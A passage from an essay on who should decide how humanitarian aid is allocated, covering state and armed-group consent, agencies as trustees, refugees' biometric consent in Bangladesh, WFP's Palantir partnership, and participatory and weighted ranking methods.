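Under the law of armed conflict, an impartial organisation may offer relief to any party to a conflict but needs the state's agreement before it starts work. The state's freedom to refuse is limited. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC, 2014) describes the state's decision as "not discretionary". If people's needs are unmet and the organisation is impartial, the state has no lawful ground for a general refusal. Military necessity can justify closing a road for a time, but not banning relief altogether. ICRC's *IHL and Humanitarian Assistance* notes that some lawyers also consider a refusal certainly arbitrary if it affects only people of one race or religion.

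The ICRC holds that even an unlawful refusal of consent does not entitle an agency to cross the border without permission. The UN Security Council can remove the need for consent, and first did so in 2014, when it authorised UN agencies to bring aid into Syria through specified border crossings.

Lawyers disagree about whose consent an aid agency needs to enter territory that a state has lost to an armed group. Suppose rebels hold the town where the family is sheltering, and the agency can reach it directly from a neighbouring country. Common Article 3 of the Geneva Conventions allows an impartial body to offer its services to "the Parties to the conflict", without specifying who must agree. Some lawyers conclude that the rebels' agreement is enough. But Article 18(2) of the second Additional Protocol, a 1977 treaty on civil wars, requires the consent of "the High Contracting Party concerned",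 which means a state.

Supporters of the first view reply that the state is not "concerned" if the trucks never cross land it controls. The *Oxford Guidance on the Law Relating to Humanitarian Relief Operations* (2022), which OCHA commissioned, argues that this reading is hard to accept, because the territory still belongs to the state and the clause would sometimes refer to nobody. It favours always requiring the state's consent but giving the state fewer grounds to refuse aid for people in rebel territory. The ICRC also considers the state's consent necessary, and for practical reasons it also seeks the armed group's consent. Under either reading, an agency that drives into the town without the rebels' agreement puts its drivers in danger.

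### Can an armed group make the same claim?

Part of the sovereignty argument also applies to de facto authorities. Under the Oxford guidance, an armed group that controls territory has a responsibility to meet civilians' needs if the state cannot or does not. The group can also complain that a foreign register gives outsiders power, perhaps with more reason than a recognised government, because the group's enemies may be funding the agency that keeps the list. The Houthis in northern Yemen raised a similar objection to WFP's fingerprint registration.

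But the law does not give an armed group a state's authority over borders and residence. The group needs to know roughly how many people it has to feed, and totals are enough. A list of names, ages and addresses would also help it find recruits and opponents.

An agency can negotiate with such a group without recognising it. Offers of relief do not change the legal status of a party to a conflict, and the ICRC insists that they are not a sign of support. But as Anderson argued, negotiating with a commander still gives him some political legitimacy. The agency can limit this effect by agreeing only on what the delivery requires, such as a route, a date and an inspection of the trucks. If the commander's men hand out ration cards with his emblem, families will reasonably conclude that he decides who gets food.

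Both states and armed groups have what lawyers call a right of control over relief. They may set technical arrangements for a delivery, as long as they do not delay it unduly or make it impossible. A soldier can check that a truck is carrying flour and not rifles without knowing who will eat the flour, so I see no reason to extend this right to the register of recipients.

### When the government is the danger

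Suppose the father of the family deserted from the army, and the interior ministry asks the agency for the names of everyone sheltering in the district, citing resolution 46/182.

In this family's case, the premise of the sovereignty argument counts against the government. The state has the primary role in aid because it has a duty to care for people, so it cannot invoke that role to find a man it intends to torture. But the government still controls access, and the agency needs its consent to work.

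Leaving the father's name off the list would not solve the problem. He may never have told the agency that he deserted. If the ministry counts the people in the school and compares the total with the list, it will learn that someone is hiding. If 20 of the district's 1,000 families have reason to fear the ministry, the agency probably cannot tell which 20, so it has to protect all 1,000 or none. Even a government that poses no threat itself may pass the data to one that does, as Bangladesh did when it gave Rohingya refugees' details to Myanmar.

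Governments can object that an agency takes sides when it decides which of them are dangerous. The agency can avoid this by applying the same rule everywhere. It could offer every government totals by district, age and sex, and release names only if the government states a purpose that totals cannot serve and the people concerned agree. A health ministry can plan vaccinations from totals, but a welfare ministry about to start paying families itself needs their names.

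Lebanon would have rejected such an offer because it wanted to check individuals. A refusal by UNHCR could have put aid to many refugees at risk, since 75% of refugees received some form of UNHCR cash assistance in 2023 and the government had already shown that it would block aid. UNHCR's limited transfer may therefore have been a defensible concession to pressure. But sovereignty did not entitle the government to the names while its army was carrying out summary deportations.

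### Consultation and control

The sovereignty argument best supports a right to be consulted. Officials often know which bridge is down and which clinic has closed, and they will run the schools when the agency leaves. Consulting them does recipients little harm as long as the agency can reject bad advice. An armed group that runs the local hospital can expect to be consulted for the same practical reasons.

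The argument gives much less support to letting a government set the ranking. A government spending its own welfare budget may rank families as its laws provide. But the legal rules on humanitarian access cover foreign relief only if it is impartial, and governments at war may not want to rank people by need. The Oxford guidance recounts that during the negotiation of the Additional Protocols, some states held that a warring party could put military necessity ahead of humanitarian criteria, for example to keep its soldiers healthy. An army may have good reasons for that priority, but an agency that adopted it would no longer be giving aid by need.

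After an earthquake, an elected government might ask an aid agency to start with households that have a child under five, as the government's own welfare programme does. The agency would often be right to agree, because the rule is a reasonable measure of need and families would face one set of criteria instead of two. It would have the same reasons to agree if a local charity had suggested the rule. If the same elected government then asked the agency to move the governing party's supporters up the list, the agency should refuse.

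## The case for serving humanitarian principles through the agency

An agency that refuses to move the governing party's supporters up the aid list owes the government a reason. The usual reason is that the agency is a trustee, holding food and money for people in need on terms set by the humanitarian principles. Nobody else can change those terms, even if they paid for the food or control the roads used to deliver it. If that is right, allocation software should follow the agency's mandate and not the wishes of any party involved.

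Private trusts work much the same way. Suppose a grandmother puts money into a trust for her grandchildren's schooling and appoints a lawyer to manage it. If she later tells him to invest it in a friend's restaurant, he has to refuse, even though the money used to be hers. He also has to refuse if his landlord threatens to lock him out of his office unless he hands over some of the money, or if the eldest grandchild asks for the youngest one's share.

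A trustee agency would judge a request by its content, whoever sent it. It would refuse a donor that wanted its allies served first, and it would also refuse a mother who asked to go ahead of a hungrier neighbour, although the aid is for people like her. The agency could then refuse a donor and a militia for the same reason, which it could not do if it obeyed anyone who could stop the programme.

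This approach works only if the principles are definite enough to settle disputes and the agency applies them faithfully, and both conditions are open to doubt.

### Who decides, according to the agencies

The ICRC, which adopted an AI policy in 2024, describes its approach as "driven by our mandate and Fundamental Principles" (reprinted in The Living Library's *Building a Responsible Humanitarian Approach*). In *Trying to square the circle*, the policy adviser Devidal (2024) explains that staff should start from a humanitarian problem, ask whether AI helps with it, and not use AI at all where effective safeguards are missing. A Digital Governance Board oversees compliance. On individual cases, ICRC's *Adopting a human-centred approach to the development and use of AI* holds that "humans must always remain in control of decisions that affect people's lives".

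UNHCR (2025) also grounds its AI work in its mandate and the humanitarian principles. It is developing a machine-learning tool to find where applications for refugee status get stuck, so that managers can, for example, send interpreters where interviews are backing up. The tool is "not aimed at automating eligibility decisions". UNHCR also uses what it calls AI-powered models, without specifying their type, to check registrations for duplicates and for refugees who misstate their needs. A trustee would want the same models used to find families whom clerks had wrongly left out, since missing a hungry family breaches impartiality at least as badly as feeding one that doesn't need help.

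WFP presents itself as a trustee answerable to both recipients and donors. WFP (2023) calls protecting recipients' data "a fundamental duty of care to those WFP serves", and WFP's *Internal audit and investigations* promises donors that the agency will use "funds entrusted to us" appropriately. Neither promise settles what happens when a donor wants the recipients' data.

The ICRC and UNHCR commitments prevent software from deciding alone, but they do not specify whether the human who decides should be a registration clerk, a country director or a ministry official. Whoever decides will need to get an answer from the principles.

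### Feeding people through a party that profits

Suppose the only road into the town passes a checkpoint where a commander takes a tenth of every load. The agency has 1,000 tonnes of food, enough for about 67,000 people for a month at 15 kilograms each. After his cut, there is enough for 60,000. The principle of humanity clearly favours sending the trucks. But the commander's men will eat or sell the other 100 tonnes, and their enemies will accuse the agency of supplying them.

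Almost every aid delivery in a war benefits some fighter, so neutrality can't require that none ever do. Holding back the trucks wouldn't be neutral in its effects either, since civilians would go hungry because they live on the commander's side of the front. The Red Cross movement stays neutral to keep the confidence of all sides. If neutrality is mainly a means of reaching people, feeding 60,000 of them should outweigh a modest loss.

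That reasoning weakens as the commander's share grows. If he takes half, the agency feeds about 33,000 people but gives him 500 tonnes to help prolong a war that may displace more people than the agency feeds. The principles do not specify how large a share is acceptable. An agency could set a ceiling of 15% on both sides of the front and have software enforce it as a fixed rule. This would be even-handed, but the agency would have chosen the 15% itself.

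### Serving only the people within reach

WFP has told its board that violence and strained systems for coordinating access make it harder for aid workers to reach the hungriest communities. An agency can rank everyone it reaches strictly by need and still produce the result a warring party wants. If the army closes the eastern half of a district, for example, people there get no aid, however accurately the agency ranks people in the western half.

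The agency may also lose the data that shows where people need aid. In Sudan, fewer than half of the child-malnutrition surveys planned for 2025 took place, despite the famine, according to the Center for Global Development. WFP has reduced its sample sizes, and nobody now monitors some areas that seemed less vulnerable. A statistical model cannot estimate hunger well in a place with no recent data. Its designers can at least make it label such a place "unknown", so that nobody mistakes a missing survey for low need.

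Cost is harder to deal with. Suppose trucks can supply a family in the west for $50, while a hungrier family in the east needs a helicopter at $350. With $35,000 the agency can help 700 western families or 100 eastern ones. If it follows "the most urgent first" literally, it will send helicopters until the money runs out. The principle of humanity seems to favour the trucks unless each eastern family benefits more than seven times as much as a western one. The principles forbid the agency to drop the east because the army wants it to, but they don't settle how many western families it may leave hungry to reach one in the east.

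### Taking money with conditions

WFP has reported that its resources fell by almost 40%, which makes it harder to turn down money that comes with conditions. The principle of independence allows an agency to accept government money as long as it keeps its own aims separate from the donor's.

Suppose a donor offers $1 million for district A only, although people in district B are hungrier. The agency should usually accept, because refusing would lose A the money without helping B, and if the agency has unrestricted funds, it can move those to B. If the donor also wants the register of names, or insists that the agency leave B, the agency should refuse, because the grant would harm people it does not help. A reasonable rule is that donors may restrict how the agency uses their own money, but not how it uses money from others.

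Even this rule can fail over time. If most grants are for A, after five years the warehouses, the experienced staff and the surveys will all be in A. The agency will know little about B and will find it expensive to return, even though no single grant compromised its independence.

The principles therefore rule out many practices, including party lists and the sale of names. They leave the agency to make important choices about the ceiling on losses, how much weight to give people who are hard to reach, and how much restricted money it can safely take.

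### The agency is a party too

The main objection to the trustee argument is that agencies have their own interests, such as raising money, keeping staff and protecting their reputations. An agency that depends on donations has reason to keep quiet about theft and its own mistakes, and software that follows the agency's mandate will in practice follow the managers who interpret it.

WFP's inspector general told the agency's board that the office had cut its budget by 8.6%, or $1.79 million, and frozen 11 positions in 2025. At the current pace, the office will audit each high-risk part of WFP's work every 3.1 years and each low-risk part every 13.7 years. The office dropped five planned audits and postponed another because management asked it to, citing possible disruption. The budget cut was much smaller than the fall in WFP's resources, so it does not look like an attempt to weaken oversight,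 and the inspector general still considered the office independent. But a trustee should not have much say over when it is audited. A cyberattack on WFP tested its duty of care more directly. Fatafta, Coppi and Khan (2026), in *Surveilled, targeted, and now hacked*, called the resulting data breach massive and urged the agency to protect Palestinians in Gaza.

Agencies can reply that every trustee has interests, and that the remedy is supervision. WFP does publish criticism by its own inspectors, which is how outsiders know about the dropped audits. But the family in the school building lacks the recourse that the grandchildren have under a private trust, where they can go to court and have a judge remove the lawyer. The family cannot sue WFP in a local court, because UN agencies have immunity, and it has no vote on WFP's board. The board's members are states, including donors and host governments,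 so the parties that the principles are supposed to restrain also supervise WFP.

Managers may not know which AI tools their staff use. In a 2025 survey of 2,539 people in 144 countries and territories, 93% had used AI tools but only 22% said their organisation had a formal AI policy, according to Alternatives Humanitaires' *Humanitarian artificial intelligence begins before the model* (2026). In a January 2026 follow-up, the figures were 95% and under a quarter. People who use AI are probably more likely to answer a survey about it, and using a chatbot to draft a report is very different from using one to rank families for aid. Still, an agency with no rules for using AI tools can hardly hold them to its principles.

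### What suppliers can change

Software companies can affect aid even though they are not principals and hardly anyone argues that aid should serve their wishes. *Reinventing humanitarian aid procurement for the age of AI* (Coppi, 2026), a report for the digital-rights group Access Now, draws on 70 interviews, two workshops and several months of desk research. Coppi found that organisations seldom formally decide to adopt AI. Instead, suppliers add it to products the organisations already use, through updates and add-ons.

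The usual purchasing process does not catch features added to software after it is bought. A purchasing officer compares offers, picks the cheapest one that meets the specification and files the contract. This works for tents because they do not change after delivery. But a cloud service may gain a new predictive feature six months later, and nobody reviews it because there was no new purchase. Access Now's *Buyer beware* describes an American nonprofit whose chatbot began giving vulnerable users misleading and even harmful answers after a product update switched on AI features the nonprofit had not expected.

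Coppi argues that agencies used to hold recipients' trust themselves but are becoming go-betweens who ask recipients to trust a technology company. The report is better evidence of how this happens than of how often, because it gives interviewees' opinions without naming them. It also counts ordinary statistics as "algorithmic". Coppi thinks the safest option is for organisations to develop their own open-source systems with suppliers they trust, but accepts that most cannot afford this soon. Agencies also have some intermediate options. The UN's computing centre now offers UN agencies hosting and a place to test AI safely, and WFP has worked with the physics laboratory CERN and a public research institute in Luxembourg to pilot a tool that spots anomalies in registrations.

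### WFP and Palantir

The longest dispute over a supplier concerns Palantir, an American data-analytics company whose largest customers include the US military, intelligence agencies and immigration enforcement. After a pilot in 2017, WFP announced a five-year partnership with Palantir in 2019, reportedly worth $45 million. *Drop Palantir* (2026), an open letter to WFP from Global Digital Justice Forum, describes the agreement as pro bono and says WFP contracted for another $2.5 million of related support between 2017 and 2024. If so, a purchasing process based mainly on price would have given WFP little reason to turn the agreement down.

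WFP used Palantir's Foundry platform to build DOTS, a system that now covers most of its logistics and supply chain. DOTS combines data on food and its movements, and helps staff plan deliveries. Public descriptions of DOTS discuss managing supplies, not ranking households, and don't make clear how much of the system is machine learning.

WFP's best argument is financial. Privacy International's *World Food Programme signs Palantir to provide data analytics* reports that WFP said in 2019 the pilot had already saved $30 million. At WFP's present figure of 70 cents a meal, that would pay for about 43 million meals, and an agency that gave up those meals to protect its image would be a poor trustee. But the savings should be compared with what another supplier's software would have saved, which might be nearly as much.

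The campaigners object to Palantir's military customers and to its chief executive's stated wish to give America an advantage. Those customers have included Israel's defence ministry, under a formal partnership, since January 2024. Francesca Albanese, the UN's special rapporteur on the occupied Palestinian territory, has also called on the UN to review its Palantir contracts, according to PassBlue's *Palantir, Seemingly Everywhere All at Once* (2025). Devidal, writing for the ICRC, argues more generally that the choice of supplier can affect how warring parties see an agency, and therefore its access and its staff's safety. A militia that believes WFP's delivery records go to the American army may close the road even if that belief is false.

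WFP replies that Palantir's software handles no personal data. Jean-Martin Bauer, who directs its food security analysis, told a UN committee that "there's no beneficiary information transiting through that software". The campaigners answer that WFP's reporting lists DOTS among the applications used with SCOPE, its database of recipients, for "data reconciliation". Both could be right, because staff need only totals to compare rations sent with rations collected.

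Totals can be sensitive too. If deliveries to a village rise from 200 rations to 260 in a week, anyone reading the supply records can infer that about 60 families have just arrived, and an army looking for people who fled its advance would want to know that. The campaigners acknowledge there is no proof anyone has used WFP's data to restrict civilians' access to food.

WFP's auditors have also been critical. According to the letter, a leaked internal audit from August 2025 rated failures in privacy and risk management as high priority and found no "clearly defined exit strategy". A legal audit in 2020 had reportedly flagged wording that let Palantir use data for "performance improvement". The missing exit strategy may matter most for the trustee argument, because if WFP could not move its food without DOTS, Palantir would have the same kind of power over it as a large donor.

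WFP has nevertheless renewed the partnership for five years, according to the campaigners. Their letter dates the renewal to July 2026, but Kimery's *UN moves to renew Palantir deal despite unresolved privacy, governance risks* (2026) reported on 10 August that WFP was still preparing it. In October, APC's *Drop Palantir* (2026) described the renewal as complete. Martin and Tsui, in *Undoing Platform Humanitarianism*, take the partnership's survival to suggest that public objections cannot stop such deals. Seven years of criticism did not stop this deal, but one case can't establish that objections cannot stop others.

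### Do organisations ever refuse?

If agencies' principles constrain them, we should expect them to sometimes turn down useful software. Ali, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) looked for such refusals in *AI Adoption Across Mission-Driven Organizations*. Between March and May 2025 they interviewed 15 AI specialists and technology leaders for about an hour each, and two researchers independently coded every transcript. Eleven participants worked on the environment, three in humanitarian aid and one in development. The researchers recruited participants through a network of organisations they already work with on AI, and two of the paper's authors work for the conservation group WWF.

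Some participants had refused certain AI tools or uses. One kept AI out of recruitment and the management of personal data because of concerns about bias and privacy. Another rejected ChatGPT because it was not open source, and would not use AI-supported decisions that nobody could explain. A third preferred Microsoft's Copilot because the organisation's data stayed in its own SharePoint system. Ali and colleagues conclude that commitments such as neutrality and community trust can set limits on AI use, and are not simply weighed against efficiency.

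All three of these participants worked for environmental organisations, so the study is weak evidence about aid. Its humanitarian participants gave more practical reasons for caution, such as scarce data and fast-changing situations. One feared "missing vulnerable populations". That is a good reason to hold back, but an agency that cared only about competence might hold back for the same reason.

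Nine of the 15 said they depended considerably on outside AI companies. Three of them, including one from a humanitarian organisation, said that donors' procurement requirements and a lack of in-house expertise kept them from exploring alternatives. Even if an agency in that position refused to let a donor choose its recipients, it might still have to rank them with software that the donor's rules had in effect chosen.

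## The case for serving recipients

A trustee agency already says it acts for recipients, but it decides what is good for them, and they may disagree. If recipients were the first principal, their judgement would take priority over anyone else's.

Recipients' strongest claim is that they lose the most when the system is wrong. Until April 2026, refugees in the Rohingya camps in Bangladesh received food worth $12 per person per month. Software that wrongly keeps a family of six on the list wastes $72 of donors' money a month, but if it wrongly drops the family, six people lose most of what they eat.

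Recipients also can't get what they need elsewhere. The Rohingya journalist Zonaid points out in *Why the Rohingya Refugees in Bangladesh Need Work, Not Just Rations* (2026) that the more than one million Rohingya in the camps cannot legally work or move about freely. Michigan Public's *Food assistance slashed for hundreds of thousands of Rohingya refugees* (2026) reports that they can't safely go home either, because the army that attacked them in 2017 still controls Myanmar. When WFP replaced the flat ration with $12, $10 or $7 per person, depending on each household's assessed food insecurity, a family that lost $5 per person had no legal way to earn it back.

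Finally, recipients know things that the register doesn't record. In MSF's *Bangladesh*, a collection of patients' testimonies, a mother of four on the $10 ration says that the food lasts half the month and that she trades rice for eggs and medicine. The agency's records would show only that she collected the rice. But she can't know whether people in another district are hungrier, so this kind of knowledge gives recipients a better claim to shape choices within their own community than choices between communities.

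Aid agencies have already accepted much of this argument under the name "accountability to affected people". In 2011 the Inter-Agency Standing Committee (IASC), which coordinates humanitarian agencies, adopted commitments to inform recipients, hear their complaints and involve them in decisions. In 2016 large donors and agencies promised a "participation revolution" in an agreement called the Grand Bargain.

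In 2025 UNHCR and WFP stopped giving every household in Kenya's Kakuma refugee camp the same support and sorted households into four categories, the upper two of which get no food. Joljol Yahya, who has lived in the camp as a refugee for more than a decade, writes that the agencies consulted refugees only after designing the scheme. Many refugees remain unsure of the criteria, so they can't tell whether a fixed rule or a statistical model put them in their category. The scheme affects Yahya himself, and some of the research he cites is older than the scheme, so his article is better read as testimony than as a survey.

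However high the stakes, a system cannot give every recipient what they ask for when 100 families want 30 places, because no rule can put all of them first. But a family that refuses to give its fingerprints takes little or nothing from its neighbours. Recipients therefore have a good claim to decide individually about their own data, and together about how families are ranked.

### Consent when food depends on a scan

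Consent is valid only if the person knows and understands what the agency will collect and who will see it, has a real alternative, and is free to withdraw later.

Suppose a clerk tells the father in the school building, truthfully and in his own language, that the agency will scan his eyes and that the ministry may get a copy. He understands, and he agrees because his family will get no food otherwise. A better leaflet would not give him a real alternative. He also can't freely withdraw if withdrawing would end the ration and the ministry would keep its copy.

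In May 2023 UNHCR and the Bangladeshi government announced a compulsory update of refugees' records in the Nayapara and Kutupalong camps, according to Biometric Update's *UNHCR biometric verification standoff leaves 400 refugee families off food aid list*. The update covered the faces, irises and fingerprints of everyone aged five and over. About 400 Rohingya families refused, and in March 2025 they lost their rations and cooking fuel. A fixed rule was enough to cut them off. Records that nobody had re-verified became inactive, and people with inactive records got no food.

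Reports differ on how many people this affected. The Diplomat's *UNHCR Defends Biometric Enrollment Push for Rohingya Refugees* (2025) gives 300 to 400 families, while Rohingya Khobor's *Biometric Aid Cutoff* (2025) reports roughly 400 individuals. An opinion article, The Diplomat's *No Fingerprint, No Food* (2025), puts the total at 2,000 people or more.

In interviews for the opinion article, the refugees gave several reasons. Many held UNHCR papers from 1991 and 1992 and feared that the new cards would cancel them. The new cards leave out the word "Rohingya", which the Bangladeshi government does not allow on documents, and families worried that this would weaken their claim to citizenship if they returned to Myanmar. They also wanted a written guarantee that their data would not go to Myanmar. They had grounds for concern. Human Rights Watch's *UN Shared Rohingya Data Without Informed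 Consent* (2021) found that Bangladesh gave Myanmar data UNHCR had collected, in some cases without refugees' informed consent.

UNHCR told Biometric Update that it had explained the purpose of the exercise and the right to object, and had counselled refugees individually and in groups. It reviewed the families' objections and found no specific risk that would justify an exemption. It said food is "reserved for the verified population", but clinics, schools and shelter remain open to everyone, and the families can still register at any time. UNHCR argued that it needs safeguards against aid being diverted, especially as funding shrinks.

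The two sides disagree about the clinics. In a letter of 17 March 2025, UNHCR's head of operations in Cox's Bazar wrote that people without biometric registration could not receive humanitarian assistance. A refugee in Kutupalong told The Diplomat that clinics had turned people away for showing old papers. The clinics may have been officially open to everyone while their staff asked for the new card.

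Accounts also differ on whether the families were properly informed. One refugee recalled, "They said it was optional, then they took away our food." Others said they never received proper consent forms in Bangla or Rohingya. UNHCR's notice did warn that anyone who declined would lose assistance, so at least some families could have known the penalty. UNHCR promised only that it does not itself share *biometric* data with Myanmar. Zonaid reports that Bangladesh has shared data on 829,000 Rohingya with Myanmar, so UNHCR's promise could be true without answering the families' question.

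Nobody disputes that families who refused the scan got no food. That alone makes the consent invalid under UNHCR's own data protection policy, which requires consent to be "freely given". Refugees could not rely on the right to object either, because they need "legitimate grounds" and UNHCR decides what counts.

UNHCR's best reply is that it doesn't need consent. It told The Diplomat that biometrics are essential to its mandate, and governments also require fingerprints for passports. But then UNHCR should call the scan compulsory and show that a less intrusive check wouldn't work. At $12 each, food for 2,000 people costs $24,000 a month, about 0.2% of the cost of feeding the 1.13 million refugees whose biometrics are on file. The loss would be small even if none of the 2,000 existed, and some clearly did, since they held a sit-in.

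UNHCR could reasonably worry that more people would refuse if there were no penalty, including those who had registered twice. It could have asked the families to come in person each month with their old papers, which would be tiresome enough to deter most people without a serious objection from refusing. Bangladesh ran the exercise jointly and might have vetoed this arrangement. In that case UNHCR was giving way to a host government, as it did in Lebanon, and should have said so.

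### WeBuildAI: a food charity's parties vote by model

The ranking is harder because recipients have to decide it together. The best-known attempt to let the affected parties write an allocation rule took place at 412 Food Rescue, a Pittsburgh charity that collects surplus food from shops and sends volunteers to drive it to organisations such as food pantries and shelters. Lee, Kusbit and colleagues worked with the charity for a year and described the project in *WeBuildAI* (2019). The charity's dispatchers matched donations to organisations by hand, often choosing whatever was convenient, and 20% of the organisations received 70% of the donations.

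The study had 23 participants: three members of the charity's staff, eight people from organisations that receive the food, six volunteers (counting a couple who took part together as one) and six people from donor organisations. The researchers first chose eight factors that mattered to people involved in the service, including travel time, local poverty and the date of an organisation's last donation.

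Each participant then saw 40 to 50 pairs of imaginary organisations and chose which of the two should get the food. The researchers used these choices to fit a formula with a weight for each factor. Lee and colleagues call this machine learning, though a formula this simple is close to the statistical models behind proxy means tests. Participants who continued also wrote a scoring rule by hand. Fifteen people compared their own rule with their fitted formula, and ten preferred the formula. One pantry director kept his own rule even though the formula predicted his later choices better (90% against 76%), because he thought policy should follow from principles and not from case-by-case reactions.

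When a donation comes in, every participant's model ranks all the organisations that could take it. A voting method called the Borda count combines the rankings. With three organisations, the first in a model's ranking gets two points, the second gets one and the last gets none. Participants thought some groups should count for more, and on average they gave the staff 46 votes out of 100, recipient organisations 24, volunteers 19 and donors 11.

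If the staff rank the organisations A, B, C and everyone else ranks them C, B, A, C wins with 2 × 54 = 108 points, against 100 for B and 92 for A. If the donors rank them as the staff do, A wins with 2 × 57 = 114. The staff lose this vote only if all three other groups oppose them. A dispatcher sees the twelve highest-ranked organisations and makes the final choice.

Lee and colleagues ran the combined model on 1,760 past donations and compared its choices with what the dispatchers had done.

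| | Dispatchers | Combined model |
|---|---|---|
| Share of donations going to the less-served half of organisations | about 5% | about 20% |
| Median poverty rate where the food went | 18.3% | 21.6% |
| Median distance driven | 6.15 miles | 5.5 miles |

Participants also said they trusted the algorithm and the charity more, though one volunteer lost some trust in the charity when she saw how little weight its staff gave to poverty.

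The test does not show how much of the improvement came from participation. Choosing organisations at random spread the donations more evenly than the model did, so almost any consistent rule might have helped. The extra food for poor areas is better evidence that participation made a difference, because the staff's models put most weight on travel time and the last donation, while the other groups weighted the factors more equally. But Lee and colleagues did not test a formula built by the staff alone.

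Lee and colleagues did not give a vote to the people who eat the food, because those people usually don't know how it reaches them and because the charity had no contact details for them. Staff of the recipient organisations, one of which was an animal shelter, spoke for them instead. In 2019 the researchers planned to put the system into use and to include the people who eat the food in a later version.

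Participatory design has since become a research field, but a review, *The Participatory Turn in AI Design* (2023), found that projects varied widely and had no shared set of principles. *The Right to AI* (2025) cites WeBuildAI as evidence that participation can build trust, but warns that people tire of consultations that change nothing. Nowak names WeBuildAI among the precedents for AllotNet, which is meant to learn from people's answers to 27 dilemmas about sharing out aid. By November 2026 only 12 people, all internal testers, had tried the questionnaire. Once it opens, it will study how people across cultures would divide aid, but most of them may never have needed any.

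### What happens when villagers choose

Poor villagers have already chosen recipients themselves, using index cards. *Targeting the Poor* (Alatas, Banerjee and colleagues, 2012) reports an experiment run with Indonesia's government in 640 neighbourhoods of about 54 households each. The selected households got a single payment of about $3.

In a third of the neighbourhoods, chosen at random, officials used a proxy means test based on 49 traits. In another third, residents met with a facilitator and ranked households by placing a card for each one along a string that ran from "poorest" to "most well-off". In the remaining third, residents ranked all the households, and officials then applied the test to those ranked poorest.

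Measured by household consumption, the formula misclassified 30% of households and the meetings misclassified 33%, counting both the poor who were left out and the better-off who were included. Most of the difference came from households near the poverty line, and the meetings were about as good as the formula at finding the very poor. In a simulation of payments of about $10 a month, the formula cut the poverty rate from 33.9% to 31.5% and the meetings cut it to 32.0%, a difference too small to distinguish from chance.

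The difference in satisfaction was much larger. Neighbourhoods that held meetings made 60% fewer complaints, and the neighbourhood heads were 38 percentage points more likely to call the method appropriate. Where officials applied the formula after a meeting, residents were not significantly more satisfied than where officials used the formula alone. They may have resented being overruled, or just disliked the list that the formula produced. Either way, an agency that asks recipients for a ranking and then overrides it should not expect much goodwill.

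The meetings made more errors than the formula under the government's definition of poverty, but residents judged poverty differently. At the same level of consumption, they counted widowed households as poorer, and they cared more about a household's capacity to earn. Their rankings also matched households' assessments of their own welfare better than the formula's did. If recipients are the principal, some of the errors attributed to the meetings were actually the formula's.

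Recipients in these neighbourhoods mostly reached a consensus, although people who doubt that recipients can decide together often point to disagreements among them. Meetings lasted 1.7 hours on average, and participants got tired. Their rankings were more accurate than the formula's for the first cards but got worse as the meeting went on, so several short meetings would probably help.

Another worry is that local leaders will take over. Alatas and colleagues tested this by opening half of the meetings to everyone and limiting the others to at most seven people chosen by the neighbourhood head. The error rate was the same in both kinds of meeting, and leaders and their relatives were less likely to be selected at the meetings than by the formula, whatever their income.

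That is reassuring about Indonesian neighbourhoods, but few leaders would risk their reputation for $3, and a monthly ration is worth much more. Speaking up in a refugee camp can also be dangerous. In April 2026 UN experts wrote to Bangladesh about escalating threats against two women who defend human rights in the Rohingya camps, according to the UN Special Rapporteur on human rights defenders' *Bangladesh* (2026). An agency working there would do better to ask people privately than at a public meeting attended by the local strongman.

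### Minorities and newcomers

Even an honest vote can hurt a minority. Suppose 12 of the settlement's 100 households belong to a group that the other 88 dislike. If the 88 rank those 12 at the bottom, the Borda count will leave them without a place even if they are the hungriest.

Software that learns from people's choices can have the same problem even when nobody votes. Nowak cites a mathematical result showing that a model trained on many people's choices, without knowing the circumstances behind them, learns the same ranking as a Borda count. That method can rank an option first even if it harms a minority. AllotNet therefore keeps eight separate sets of weights so that differences between groups stay visible, but somebody still has to decide which set to use.

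A better protection is to let recipients vote on criteria rather than on families. They could decide whether a disability should count for more than a lost harvest, and the agency would apply the answer to every household. The agency would reject criteria such as ethnicity or party membership, because they violate impartiality no matter who proposes them. Voting only on criteria loses some local knowledge, since neighbours may know that a family is hungry for a reason no criterion covers. Neighbours could nominate such families for staff to add by hand, as long as they could not also have families removed.

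Newcomers are harder to protect. Zonaid gives UNHCR figures of 144,456 new arrivals in the Rohingya camps alongside 1,040,408 refugees registered earlier. A consultation held before the newcomers came would have missed about one in eight of the people who now depend on the result. Existing recipients also have a reason to keep the list short, because under a fixed budget every new family means less food for the others.

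Letting people apply for themselves helps with part of this. *Targeting the poor*, by Alatas, Banerjee and colleagues, describes a later Indonesian trial in 600 villages. Households that applied were poorer than those a proxy means test selected, and the method cost less to run. A family that arrived last night can apply even if no neighbour knows it, but it had no vote on the criteria the settlement adopted last month. The agency could keep three of the 30 places open for new arrivals and repeat the vote every few months. Residents might well object to giving up three places, and the agency would then have to overrule them.

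## The case for combining the parties' wishes, and the mathematics of doing so

An agency that overrules residents to reserve three places for newcomers is already combining wishes, since the residents decide most of the ranking and the agency decides the rest. Most aid programmes combine the parties' wishes somehow. For example, a donor picks the district, a ministry gets a few names added, neighbours give their views, and the agency decides what remains. If nobody records how much weight each party's wishes received, that weight probably depends on how much trouble each party could cause.

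The best reason to combine the parties' wishes openly is that, if all four will influence the list anyway, a published rule is better than a series of threats. A party that loses under a rule it accepted beforehand has less reason to walk out or close the road, and a rejected family can see what counted against it. Each party also knows things the others don't.

Some AI researchers describe their own task in similar terms. *Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment* (McKinlay, De Vos and colleagues, 2025) reviews 172 papers on making AI act in line with human values, and defines the task partly as balancing the conflicting ethical and political demands of different groups. But software needs a formula to balance those demands, and the parties will disagree about the formula too.

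### Two places and four households

Suppose the agency has two places left and four households want them. Household A is the family in the school building, whose father deserted from the army. Each party scores each household from 0 to 10, giving higher scores to the households it more strongly wants to get a place.

| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Donor | 3 | 8 | 9 | 2 |
| Government | 0 | 6 | 10 | 1 |
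| Agency | 10 | 8 | 3 | 6 |
| Recipients | 9 | 7 | 3 | 8 |

The donor and the government like C best, while the agency and the recipients like A best. Every party gives B at least 6, though none likes it best.

There are several ways to turn these scores into a decision. All of those below are fixed rules, and none needs machine learning.

A weighted sum multiplies each party's score by a weight and adds the results:

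total for a household = w₁ × donor + w₂ × government + w₃ × agency + w₄ × recipients

With every weight equal to 1, the totals are 22, 29, 25 and 17, so B and C get the places.

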